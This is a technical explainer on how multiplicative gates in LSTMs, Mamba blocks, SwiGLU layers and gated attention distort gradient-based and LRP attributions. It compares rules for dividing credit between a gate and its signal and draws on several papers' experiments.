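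Mamba is a newer architecture that also reads sequences step by step. At its core is a selective state-space model, which Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write as

hₜ = Āₜ·hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ·xₜ, yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

Here Āₜ does the work of a forget gate and B̄ₜ that of an input gate. The model is "selective" because it computes Āₜ, B̄ₜ and Cₜ from the input. Each Mamba block then multiplies the result by one more gate:

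y = SSM(x) ⊙ SiLU(Wx), with SiLU(u) = u·σ(u)

Transformers have a similar product in their feed-forward layers. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe SwiGLU as the default choice in modern language models. It multiplies a linear branch by a SiLU branch:

SwiGLU(x) = (Px) ⊙ SiLU(Wx)

Some models gate attention too. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants and got the best results from a sigmoid gate on each head's output, Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW). Even ordinary attention has a kind of gate, because its softmax computes weights that multiply the values. A later section covers this.

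### Why the product counts twice

In this example, a gate of 0.5x multiplies a signal of 3x to give the output y. At x = 2, the gate is 1, the signal is 6, and y is 6. By the product rule, the slope of y is 0.5 · 6 + 3 · 1 = 6. Multiplying the slope by x gives a score of 12, twice the value of y it should explain.

In Proposition 4.3 of their paper, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive this for the gate in a Mamba block. Let f be the network's output and let z_A and z_B be the two factors, both linear in x. Then

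∂f/∂x · x = ∂f/∂y · (z_A′·z_B + z_A·z_B′) · x = ∂f/∂y · (z_A·z_B + z_A·z_B) = 2 · ∂f/∂y · y

The middle step works because a linear function without a bias equals its slope times its input, so z_A′·x = z_A and z_B′·x = z_B.

In the example, gradient×input gives 6 to the gate and 6 to the signal. Each score is right on its own, since setting either factor to zero reduces the product by 6. The two effects overlap completely, much as the effects of two residual blocks overlap in part. The error appears one step further down, where the two scores are added at the shared input x. They total 12, although removing x reduces the product by only 6.

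Counting the biases does not correct the total. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) study FullGrad, which also scores each bias by multiplying its value by its gradient. Suppose the gate is 0.5x + 1. At x = 2 the gate equals 2 and the product is 12. The input now scores 18 and the bias scores 6, for a total of 24. They prove that the total is always twice the product when FullGrad's scores for each factor alone would add up to that factor's value.

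Both results are cases of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree k if scaling all its inputs by a positive number α scales its value by αᵏ:

F(αx) = αᵏ · F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives

x · ∇F(x) = k · F(x)

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient×input scores. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (2026) uses this identity to build networks that are guaranteed to be gradients of homogeneous functions. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) applies the case k = 1 to ReLU networks. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so its scores sum to its output. Multiplying two functions adds their degrees, so a product of two such networks has degree 2 and its scores sum to twice its output.

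The theorem also explains why integrated gradients avoid the doubling. The gradient of a function of degree k has degree k − 1, which *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses in its proofs. On the straight line from a zero baseline to x, the gradient at αx is therefore αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients equal the gradient×input scores divided by k, which is exactly the excess factor. Computing them takes many passes through the network instead of one.

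### How the doubling grows with depth

Two products in sequence double the total credit twice. For example, let h₁ = x · x and h₂ = h₁ · h₁, where x = 2 and h₂ is the output.

| Layer | Value | Gradient of the output | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ (output) | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| h₁ | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| x | 2 | 32 | 64 |

Each layer carries the whole output, so each should have a total of 16. These scores would make the input seem four times as important as the top layer. Ten products in a row would inflate the input's total by a factor of 1,024.

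*Dead Directions* (2026) finds the same compounding in a different calculation. It derives how fast a SwiGLU layer's output shrinks when its weights along one direction shrink in proportion to a small number t. The output of one layer shrinks as t³. In a stack of n layers without residual connections, each layer is quadratic in its input, so the exponent is 3(2ⁿ − 1) rather than 3n. For three layers, the output therefore shrinks as t²¹ rather than t⁹.

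In a plain chain, the doubling doesn't change the ranking within each layer, but it can when some routes to the output pass through more gates than others. Suppose the output is x₁² + 3x₂ and both inputs equal 2. The first term contributes 4 and the second 6, but gradient×input assigns 8 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, so it ranks two inputs in the same layer in the wrong order.

A residual path reduces the growth. Suppose a gated block adds 0.25h² to a stream that carries h = 2. The output is 2 + 1 = 3, and its slope is 1 + 0.5h = 2, so gradient×input gives 4. That is a third too much rather than double, because only the block's contribution of 1 is counted twice.

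In general, passing below a block of degree 2 adds that block's own score to the stream's total, so a block with a negative score lowers the total. If each of 30 gated blocks accounted for 5% of the total at its own output, the total at the bottom would be 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3 times the total at the top. Without a residual path, the total would double at each block, growing by a factor of about a billion over all 30.

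Even a factor of 4.3 is too simple a prediction for a real transformer, which usually has a normalisation layer before each gated layer. Normalisation divides by the size of its input, so its output has degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores below it sum to nearly zero. With unmodified gradients, the doubled score from a gate therefore stops at the next normalisation layer down. It reaches the inputs when an explainer corrects the gradient at the normalisation layers but not at the gate. The section on softmax attention and normalisation layers discusses this further.

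### Extra terms from SiLU and state-space layers

The doubling proof assumed that both factors are linear, but SiLU is itself a product of u and σ(u). Applying gradient×input to it gives

u · SiLU′(u) = u·σ(u) + u²·σ′(u)

The first term is the activation, and the second is an error that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues identify as one of the places where Mamba breaks conservation.

| u | SiLU(u) | Extra term | Gradient×input |
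|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.420 | 0.182 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.197 | −0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.928 |
| 6 | 5.985 | 0.089 | 6.074 |

For large positive u, the error is a small part of the score. Around u = −2, the error is larger in magnitude than the activation, so the score has the opposite sign to the activation.

The usual remedy is to treat σ(u) as a constant during the backward pass, so that no credit flows through it. The network's output doesn't change, but the slope of SiLU becomes σ(u), and multiplying that slope by u gives exactly SiLU's output, u·σ(u).

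Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe this step in a general form. They write a layer, apart from its bias, as L(x)·x, where L(x) is a multiplier that depends on the input. Its derivative has two parts:

L(x) + L′(x)·x

The first part of the gradient is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the multiplier would change if the input changed. Freezing the multiplier removes the second part. The stated reason for removing it is that it can be much larger than the first. For example, the multiplier 1 + 0.01·sin(100x) always stays within 1% of 1, but at values of x around 5 the second part swings between about −5 and 5. The drawback of freezing is that an input gets no credit for setting the multiplier, even when that was its main effect. The next section covers how to weigh this drawback at a gate.

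In a selective state-space layer, the multipliers Āₜ, B̄ₜ and Cₜ all depend on the input, and each dependence adds an error term. At the first step the memory is empty, so the output is C₁·B̄₁·x₁. Mamba computes C and the main part of B̄ as linear functions of the layer's input. The other part of B̄ is a step size that also varies with the input. If we ignore it, the output is a product of three linear factors, and gradient×input returns three times the output's value. With the gate at the end of the block included, it returns four times the value.

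### Measured failures of conservation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation in Mamba-130M, a small language model they had trained to classify movie reviews, and in Vim-S, an image classifier built from Mamba blocks. For each example, they compared the output with the sum of the input scores. Under gradient×input, the output and the sum differed severely in both models. With corrections for SiLU, the state-space layer, the gate and the normalisation layers, the two nearly matched. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to biases.

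They also tested how much each correction affects faithfulness. They measured the gap between two deletion curves, one from removing the lowest-scored inputs first and the other from removing the highest-scored first. A larger gap indicates more faithful scores, and random scores give a gap of about zero.

| Method | Movie reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU correction | 1.943 | 4.618 |
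| Without the gate correction | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space correction | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| Plain gradient×input | 0.078 | −0.018 |

The state-space layer matters most, which fits the count of three linear factors, and the SiLU term matters least. But the drops don't cleanly measure how much error each operation causes, because the corrections evidently interact. On ImageNet, a simple version of LRP with a normalisation rule but none of the rules designed for Mamba scored 2.548, while the version that lacked only the state-space correction scored 0.144.

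In EVA2-S, a vision transformer with SwiGLU layers, Mehri and colleagues also found that correcting the gate matters more than correcting SiLU. Over 100 images, the sum of the FullGrad scores differed from the output by 9.5 on average, and by 0.0 after they corrected every operation that causes a mismatch. In a deletion test where higher is better, FullGrad+, a variant that also adds up scores from every layer, reached 71.7 with all corrections. This fell to 67.0 without the correction for the SwiGLU product, to 71.6 without the one for the activation function, and to 49.9 without the one for the normalisation layers. They attribute the small effect of the activation correction to saturation, since these activations often operate where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

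All of these tests score pixels or words, so they don't show how far errors at gates distort a comparison between early and late layers.

### A nearly closed gate

Flat sigmoids make the SiLU error harmless, but they cause a different problem. Suppose a sigmoid gate's input, its pre-activation, is −6 and the signal is 10. The gate is then σ(−6) = 0.0025, and the product is 0.025. At a pre-activation of 0, the gate would be half open and the product would be 5. Moving the pre-activation from 0 to −6 therefore changes the product by −4.975.

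The gradient at −6 is 10 · σ′(−6) = 0.0247. Multiplying it by the change of −6 gives a predicted effect of −0.148, about 3% of the true effect. At the other end, where the gate is half open, the gradient is 2.5, so the predicted effect is 2.5 · (−6) = −15, about three times the true effect. This is an example of a general problem with curved functions, which has its own section.

At a SiLU gate, as in SwiGLU, the gradient can even get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the gate multiplies a signal of 10. When its pre-activation moves from 2 to −6, the product falls by 17.8, but the gradient at −6 predicts a rise of about 1.0 because SiLU slopes slightly downward there.

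In the sigmoid example, the signal's score of 0.025 is accurate, because removing the signal would lower the output by no more than that. The missing credit belongs to whatever computed the pre-activation of −6. For instance, an early attention head that detects French sentences might close the gates on English words, and the model's answer might depend on this. Gradient×input would give the head almost no credit, so here it underrates earlier components, whereas the doubling overrates them.

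Nearly closed gates seem to be common, at least in gated attention. Qiu and colleagues found that gate values were markedly sparse, and that adding gates cut the average share of attention directed to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar drop and gives a plausible reason. A head that has nothing to add can close its gate instead of attending to an uninformative token. Closing a gate is then an ordinary part of how the model works, but it is the part that gradients capture worst.

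In that paper's models, the mean gate value was about 0.11. At this value, the gradient captures roughly half of the effect of closing the gate from the half-open position. The paper also notes that gates shrink gradients, and counts this as an advantage because it makes training more stable. In an explainer, the shrinking gives the signal the correct credit, since a signal behind a gate of 0.11 contributes only 11% of its size, but it makes the gate's credit misleading.

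### Forget gates over many time steps

In a recurrent network, time acts as depth. An input at step 1 of a 100-step sequence passes through 99 more updates before the output, and in an LSTM each update multiplies the memory by a forget gate. Writing aₜ for the new information iₜ ⊙ zₜ and unrolling the memory equation gives

c_T = a_T + f_T·a_T₋₁ + f_T·f_T₋₁·a_T₋₂ + …

Arras and colleagues follow the relevance backward through this sum. They give all the relevance of each product to the signal and split sums in proportion. In a simplified LSTM whose cell input depends only on the current step, the information from k steps back then receives

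R(k steps back) = (product of the k forget gates since then) · a_T₋ₖ · r

where r is the relevance per unit of final memory. If the forget gates are all 0.9, the product after 50 steps is 0.5%. At 0.99 it is 61%, and only at exactly 1 does the fading stop. That is one reason why the same researchers propose an LSTM with the forget gate fixed at 1.

The memory holds only 0.5% of what arrived 50 steps ago, and the faded relevance correctly reflects that. The fading becomes an error when the early input had its effect in another way, such as by setting later gates, because the rule gives gates no credit.

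Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the plain gradient on sequences where the important steps were known. Each sequence had 100 steps of random noise, and a block of raised or lowered values determined its class. They trained an LSTM and measured how well the size of its gradients overlapped with that block, where 1 would be a perfect match.

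| Position of the informative block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 |

The early block is weak evidence against the explainer. The LSTM was barely better than guessing, so it had probably not learned to use the block, in which case a blank map would be right. The middle block is stronger evidence, because a network with 98.6% accuracy must be using it. This evidence still calls for some caution, because the overlap measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their pattern, and even the late block scored close to zero.

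Ismail and colleagues then added an attention mechanism at the LSTM's input, giving every time step a direct route to the end. Accuracy rose to 100% for all three positions and the overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12, with no preference for late steps. Adding attention changes the network as well as its gradients, so this result doesn't prove that the old maps were wrong. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) kept the LSTM and changed only how it was trained. With ordinary training, the maps again favoured late steps, but when training also used the network's own gradients, they highlighted the informative features wherever they were. The bias toward late steps therefore depends on what an LSTM has learned and is not an inevitable result of its forget gates.

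## Rules for dividing credit between a gate and its signal

An explainer can prevent the doubling at a gate by giving the gate and the signal shares that add up to the product's relevance. The choice of shares determines how much credit reaches the earlier components that set the gate. Arras and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the shares in an LSTM. In their notation, z_g and z_s are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal, so the product is σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s), and R is its relevance. The last column gives the two shares of R for z_g = −2 and z_s = 3.

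| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0, 1 |
| Proportional | z_g / (z_g + z_s) · R | z_s / (z_g + z_s) · R | −2, 3 |
| Absolute-value | abs(z_g) / (abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) · R | abs(z_s) / (abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) · R | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Half | R/2 | R/2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule uses a formula for addition, which suits a product badly. A gate with a pre-activation of 0 is half open and removes half of the signal, but the proportional and absolute-value rules give it no credit. When z_g is close to −z_s, the proportional rule divides by almost zero and the shares become huge. In one test, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others.

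Gradient×input produces each of these rules if the backward pass treats part of the product as a constant. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the function "detach" does this. It keeps a value but stops gradients from flowing through it. For a gate g, a signal s and their product p, the code for two of the rules is:

signal-take-all: p = detach(g) · s

half rule: p = 0.5 · g · s + 0.5 · detach(g · s)

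Both lines return g · s, so the network's output doesn't change. In the first line, the gradient is g for the signal and zero for the gate, so the signal's score is the whole product. In the second, both gradients are half their usual size, so each factor gets half of the product. A third line covers every rule in the table:

p = λ · g · detach(s) + (1 − λ) · detach(g) · s

Here the gate receives the fraction λ and the signal receives the rest.

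### The Deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all

The informal case for signal-take-all is that a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. Arras and colleagues support this with deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules by expanding a unit's relevance around a nearby point where the relevance is zero, called a root. They model the relevance of the gated product as

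R̂(z_g, z_s) = σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c

with c a constant. A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so this function is zero only where z_s = 0. The root nearest to the actual values therefore keeps z_g as it is and sets z_s to zero. In a first-order expansion around that root, each factor's term is proportional to its distance from the root. The gate's distance is zero, so it gets no credit. The signal's term is σ(z_g) · z_s · c.

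That term doesn't quite equal the relevance, because tanh flattens out. At z_s = 2, for example, the expansion uses 2, while the function uses tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. The term and the relevance are equal if the signal's tanh is removed or replaced with a ReLU.

The argument depends on the shape of the gate, and it fails for SwiGLU. Its gate is SiLU(z_g), which is zero at z_g = 0, and its signal is linear. The product is zero wherever either pre-activation is zero, so the nearest root depends on which of the two is smaller in magnitude. With z_g = 1 and z_s = 5, the nearest root sets z_g to zero, and the same expansion credits only the gate. Arras and colleagues note that an LSTM with sigmoids for both factors would suggest a different rule.

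### Tests on LSTMs

The first test used an LSTM that sorts movie reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to five words from each. They removed the most relevant words first from sentences the model had classified correctly, which should lower its accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they started with the words that had the lowest scores for the true class, which should raise it.

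For sentences the model had classified correctly, signal-take-all did as well as occlusion (leave-one-out applied to words). This is a strong result because the test also removes words, which favours occlusion. Gradient×input came next, and the half, proportional and absolute-value rules were hardly better than removing words at random. For misclassified sentences, occlusion did best and signal-take-all was among the next best, while those three rules were again close to random.

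The second test was simple arithmetic. Each sequence contained random numbers, two of which sat in a separate input channel, and the LSTM had to add those two or subtract the second from the first. The networks had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them for each task and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good explainer should give each of the two numbers a score proportional to its value and give the other steps nothing. These are the averages for addition:

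| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.82% |
| Gradient×input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.68% |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54.09% |
| Absolute-value | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18.01% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18.14% |

For subtraction, the correlation should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Only signal-take-all and gradient×input came close to both values. Occlusion reached 0.99 and −0.69, but put only a quarter of its scores on the two numbers.

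Gradient×input probably does well here because sigmoid gates are often almost fully open or closed. The gradient at such a gate is close to zero, so nearly all the credit goes to the signal, as it does under signal-take-all.

These tasks are an easy test for a rule that ignores gates. Arras and colleagues left out explicit markers for the two important numbers because nobody knows how much credit a marker should get. They also report that signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that the larger networks used their gates to store the numbers, in which case a rule that gives gates no credit would miss part of the calculation.

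### Why repeated halving fails

Under the half rule, an LSTM's forget gate takes half of the older memory's relevance at every step. Information that entered the memory ten steps ago therefore gets less than 0.1% of the relevance it would get under signal-take-all, even if every forget gate was fully open. The gate's half is divided among the current input, the LSTM's previous output and the gate's bias, and the bias's share is not passed back further.

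This halving could explain most of the half rule's poor result on addition. It makes a number's relevance depend on how long ago it appeared as well as on its size, which lowers the correlation. If the halving were the only problem, the correlations would be about 0.33 for the first number and 0.62 for the second, but the measured values were 0.29 and 0.51.

The underlying weakness is that the half rule handles two factors at a time, so its scores for a longer product depend on the order of multiplication. Take y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4:

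| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule on (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule on x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal shares for all factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both bracketings compute the same function, and a programmer could write either one, but the half rule gives x₃ twice as much credit in the first as in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The half rule violates this requirement. Leave-one-out satisfies it, because removing any one factor reduces y from 24 to 0 under either bracketing, but its scores add up to three times the output.

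Dividing relevance equally among all the factors would solve the problem for a plain product. After ten forget gates, the signal would keep 1/11 of the relevance instead of 1/1,024. But a backward method processes one operation at a time, so it would need a way to group products from different steps, even with additions between them.

Gated attention has three factors as well, since each head's output is an attention weight times a value, and the gate multiplies the result. If the half rule divides the credit at each product, the gate gets half and the other two factors get a quarter each. A program could also apply the gate to the values before the attention weights mix them. The output would be the same, but the attention weight would get half the credit instead of a quarter.

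### An event that acts through a gate

A different weakness of signal-take-all is that it cannot credit anything that acts only through a gate. Arras and colleagues demonstrated this with a small game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins. Coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag, and the agent receives the reward at the end. They trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events. The network learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter.

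In the paper's example sequence, signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, even though the coins were worth nothing without it. The half rule and the proportional rule both gave some relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. A little relevance remained inside the LSTM, mainly at the input gate of the first step.

The LSTM in this experiment had no forget gate. Its memory passed from one step to the next by plain addition, so the half rule didn't reduce the relevance of older information. This fits the explanation that the bad results in the earlier tests came more from repeated halving than from giving credit to gates.

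### The opposite result in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the half rule for the gate at the end of each Mamba block. They also tried detaching the gate, which is the signal-take-all rule. The scores below again measure the gap between the two deletion curves, so higher is better.

| Treatment of the gate | Movie reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction | 1.721 | 4.022 |
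| Signal-take-all | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Signal-take-all, which detaches the gate, did worse than leaving the doubling in place. The proposed explanation for preferring the half rule is that it better preserves the direction of the gradient. Halving shrinks the gradients of both factors equally, while detaching the gate removes one of them. Detaching the other factor, the output of the state-space layer, wasn't tested because it would cut off the path that carries information over long distances.

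The Mamba result conflicts less with the LSTM result than it seems to. In the recurrent part of Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat Āₜ, B̄ₜ and Cₜ as constants, which applies signal-take-all to the factors that act as an LSTM's forget and input gates. They use the half rule only for the gate outside the recurrence.

Halving the relevance at that outer gate does little harm, because the block computes both factors from the same input, where the two halves recombine. In an LSTM, however, the forget gate's half leaves the memory permanently.

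Mamba's gate also differs from a sigmoid, which lets through a fraction of the signal. It is a SiLU, which can be negative or much greater than 1. At a pre-activation of 4, the gate is 3.93, so it amplifies the signal almost fourfold. When the gate is this large, it and the signal enter the product in nearly the same way, and there is little reason to call one control and the other information. The ablation doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

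### Weighting the gate and signal of SwiGLU

SwiGLU resembles Mamba's outer gate, since it multiplies a SiLU branch by another branch that reads the same input. Jantsch and colleagues separate the two routes in Layer-wise Target Propagation, their method for working backward from the unembedding vector of the target word. Consider one neuron with gate pre-activation z, signal u and output SiLU(z) · u, and let k be the change in the target's logit per unit of that output. The method sends two vectors back to the layer's input x:

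signal path: w_u · SiLU(z) · k

gate path: w_g · σ(z) · u · k

Here w_u and w_g are the weights the neuron uses to compute u and z from x. Each path's score is its vector times x. The signal path gives u · SiLU(z) · k, because w_u times x is u. The gate path gives z · σ(z) · u · k, which is the same number. Each path therefore accounts for the neuron's whole contribution on its own, and so does any weighted average of the two.

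*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) uses this average in a method called MALT. For each word an audio-visual language model generates, MALT divides the logit among the video, audio and text positions. It gives the gate path weight λ and the signal path weight 1 − λ, with λ set to 1/2. The paper proves that every λ between 0 and 1 conserves the score if the layer has no biases and the backward pass treats σ(z) as a constant. Setting λ to 0 gives signal-take-all.

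Cascone and colleagues compare MALT with Dual Path Attribution (DPA), which is evidently Layer-wise Target Propagation under another name. The paper they cite for DPA has the same four authors and mentions layer-wise target propagation in its title, and the default weights are the same. They also show that with these weights DPA gives the same scores as AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. When they ran the two programs on the same inputs, the scores agreed to about one part in a million.

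A small example shows how λ can change a comparison across depth. Suppose that head A in layer 2 and head B in layer 10 both write to the residual stream, and that a SwiGLU neuron in layer 11 reads their sum. Head A adds 3 to the neuron's gate pre-activation and 1 to its signal. Head B adds 1 to the gate pre-activation and 2 to the signal. The totals are z = 4 and u = 3. Since σ(4) is 0.98, we can round it to 1, which makes the neuron's output 12. Multiplied out, this is

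(3 + 1) · (1 + 2) = 3·1 + 1·2 + 3·2 + 1·1 = 3 + 2 + 6 + 1

Head A alone produces the first term, and head B alone produces the second. The last two terms, which sum to 7, depend on both heads, and λ determines how to divide them between the heads.

| Way of scoring | Head A (layer 2) | Head B (layer 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, signal-take-all | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| λ = 1/2, half rule | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
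| λ = 1, all to the gate | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Separate ablation, σ held at 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The later head looks twice as important as the earlier one under signal-take-all, but slightly less important under the half rule. If early layers often work by setting the gates of later ones, signal-take-all will systematically underrate the early layers.

The half rule's scores here are also the Shapley values of the two heads. Head A adds 3 to the output if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 6.5. Head B adds 2 or 9, for an average of 5.5. Cascone and colleagues prove that the half rule gives Shapley values for any number of components whose contributions add up to the layer's input. In a product of two linear functions, every term involves one component or two, and the half rule splits each term that involves two equally between them.

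This is a good argument for the half rule, but it holds only for a single layer, with the sigmoid, the normalisation and everything downstream kept constant. Cascone and colleagues point out that using the rule in every layer doesn't turn the final scores into Shapley values for the network.

### How much the weighting matters

Cascone and colleagues recomputed their scores for five values of λ in nine audio-visual models. The split between video and audio changed little. Video received more credit than audio in every model, and the proportion of words for which audio received more varied by at most 8 percentage points. Other shares changed a lot. For words that describe a sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the share credited to previously generated text from 5% to 28% and reduced the share credited to biases and the start of the prompt from 59% to 23%.

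Those figures show how sensitive the scores are to λ but not which λ is best. Jantsch and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They drew insertion and deletion curves for the answer's probability, as a percentage of its original value, and scored each explainer by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. They ranked input words on movie reviews, and attention heads and neurons on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must continue a text like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

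| Weight of the gate path | Words, movie reviews | Heads and neurons, IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 0.8 | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 0.5 (half rule) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 0 (signal-take-all) | 26.2 | 45.0 |

Signal-take-all came last in both columns, the reverse of its result on LSTMs. For words, all weights near the middle worked about equally well. For heads and neurons, a weight of 0.9 scored best, at 153.4, and even giving the gate all the credit clearly beat the half rule. Jantsch and colleagues conclude that fine-grained attribution depends on the paths that control the flow of information.

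The size of the effect on IOI may be partly due to the metric. If the restored set leaves out components that work against the answer, the answer's probability can exceed its original value, which is the only way to score above 100. A set that makes the model more confident than the full network therefore scores higher than one that only reproduces the network's behaviour.

Jantsch and colleagues use equal weights in their main comparison, which covers prompts that ask for facts as well as IOI:

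| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, ranking words | 28.1 | 19.6 |
| Facts, ranking heads and neurons | 123.5 | 92.8 |
| IOI, ranking heads and neurons | 86.9 | 92.9 |

Simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations worked best on IOI. Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on IOI. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, while the rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among those with a real effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

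Both weighting experiments report a single result for the whole network, so they don't show how much credit would move between early and late layers if the weight changed. The two-head example raises the possibility of such a shift.

### What conservation guarantees at a gate

Conservation means that, for any λ, the relevance entering a gated layer from above equals the relevance leaving it below. Gates therefore don't inflate the total score, and early layers don't look more important merely because more gates lie above them. For comparing layers at different depths, this improves on a gradient that doubles at every gate.

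Conservation narrows the choice to a family of rules but does not determine how to divide the credit, so choosing among them requires some other argument or test. In the two-head example, three different divisions all add up to 12. The Layer-wise Target Propagation scores on IOI range from 45.0 to 153.4 across weights that all conserve relevance at the gate.

A rule that conserves relevance can also be less faithful than one that doesn't. In Mamba, signal-take-all conserves relevance at the gate but scored below the uncorrected gradient, which counts the product twice. MALT's terms reconstruct the logit with an average error of 0.11%, but Cascone and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the scores faithful. The scores AttnLRP gives to input positions account for a median of only 18% to 33% of the logit across the three models compared, yet MALT and AttnLRP agreed about equally well with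 the effects of removing the sound or the picture.

Conservation doesn't help with a nearly closed gate either, because the product's relevance is then tiny and λ can only divide that amount. The calculation leaves out the part of the signal that the gate blocked.

### The half rule in relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients, using the half rule at gates. The method, relevance patching, needs no extra passes through the model. In tests on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight language models, it matched activation patching better than attribution patching did, especially for feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

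Their most striking result is for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward layers, so this result is not evidence for the half rule. The improvement must come from the method's other rules, which treat attention weights, normalisation factors and part of the activation function as constants. The Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models in the same experiment do have gates, but the comparison changes all the rules at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the half rule.

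Arora and colleagues used relevance patching to score individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU layers, on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They selected the top-ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 other pairs, setting all the remaining neurons to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. IG-activations needed more neurons for the same result, and ten backward passes instead of one.

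This result also comes from testing several rules together, but it is more relevant because the credit passes through real gates. A neuron in these layers is the product of a gate and a signal, so its score doesn't depend on how that product is split. The half rule affects the score only through the gated layers above the neuron, so it has no effect on neurons in the last layer but may account for much of the score of a neuron near the bottom of the network.

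### Credit for a change

The half rule requires care in patching because its shares add up to the whole product, which is the amount lost when the input is set to zero, whereas a patch usually replaces an activation with another nonzero value. Suppose the gate and the signal both equal x, so that y = x², and x is currently 2.

| New value of x | True change in y | Gradient estimate | Half-rule estimate |
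|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.76 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| −2 | 0 | −16 | −8 |

The half rule is exact for removal, but it finds only about half the effect of a small change, for which the plain gradient is nearly right. Many tests of explainers replace words, pixels or components with zeros, so they may favour the half rule.

A rule with a reference avoids the problem. Let g′ and s′ be the values of the gate and the signal on a reference input, such as the second prompt of a patching experiment. The change in the product is then gs − g′s′, and the rule divides it as follows:

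gate: (g − g′) · (s + s′)/2

signal: (s − s′) · (g + g′)/2

This rule multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values. The shares always add up to the exact change in the product, as in every row of the table above, and they equal those from integrated gradients on a straight line between the two pairs of values. With a reference of zero, the rule becomes the half rule.

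It also credits a gate for being closed. Suppose a signal of 10 is multiplied by a gate of 0.0025, and the reference has the same signal but a half-open gate (0.5). The product is 4.975 lower than in the reference. The gate gets the full −4.975, and the signal gets nothing because it hasn't changed. The half rule would have given each of them 0.0125.

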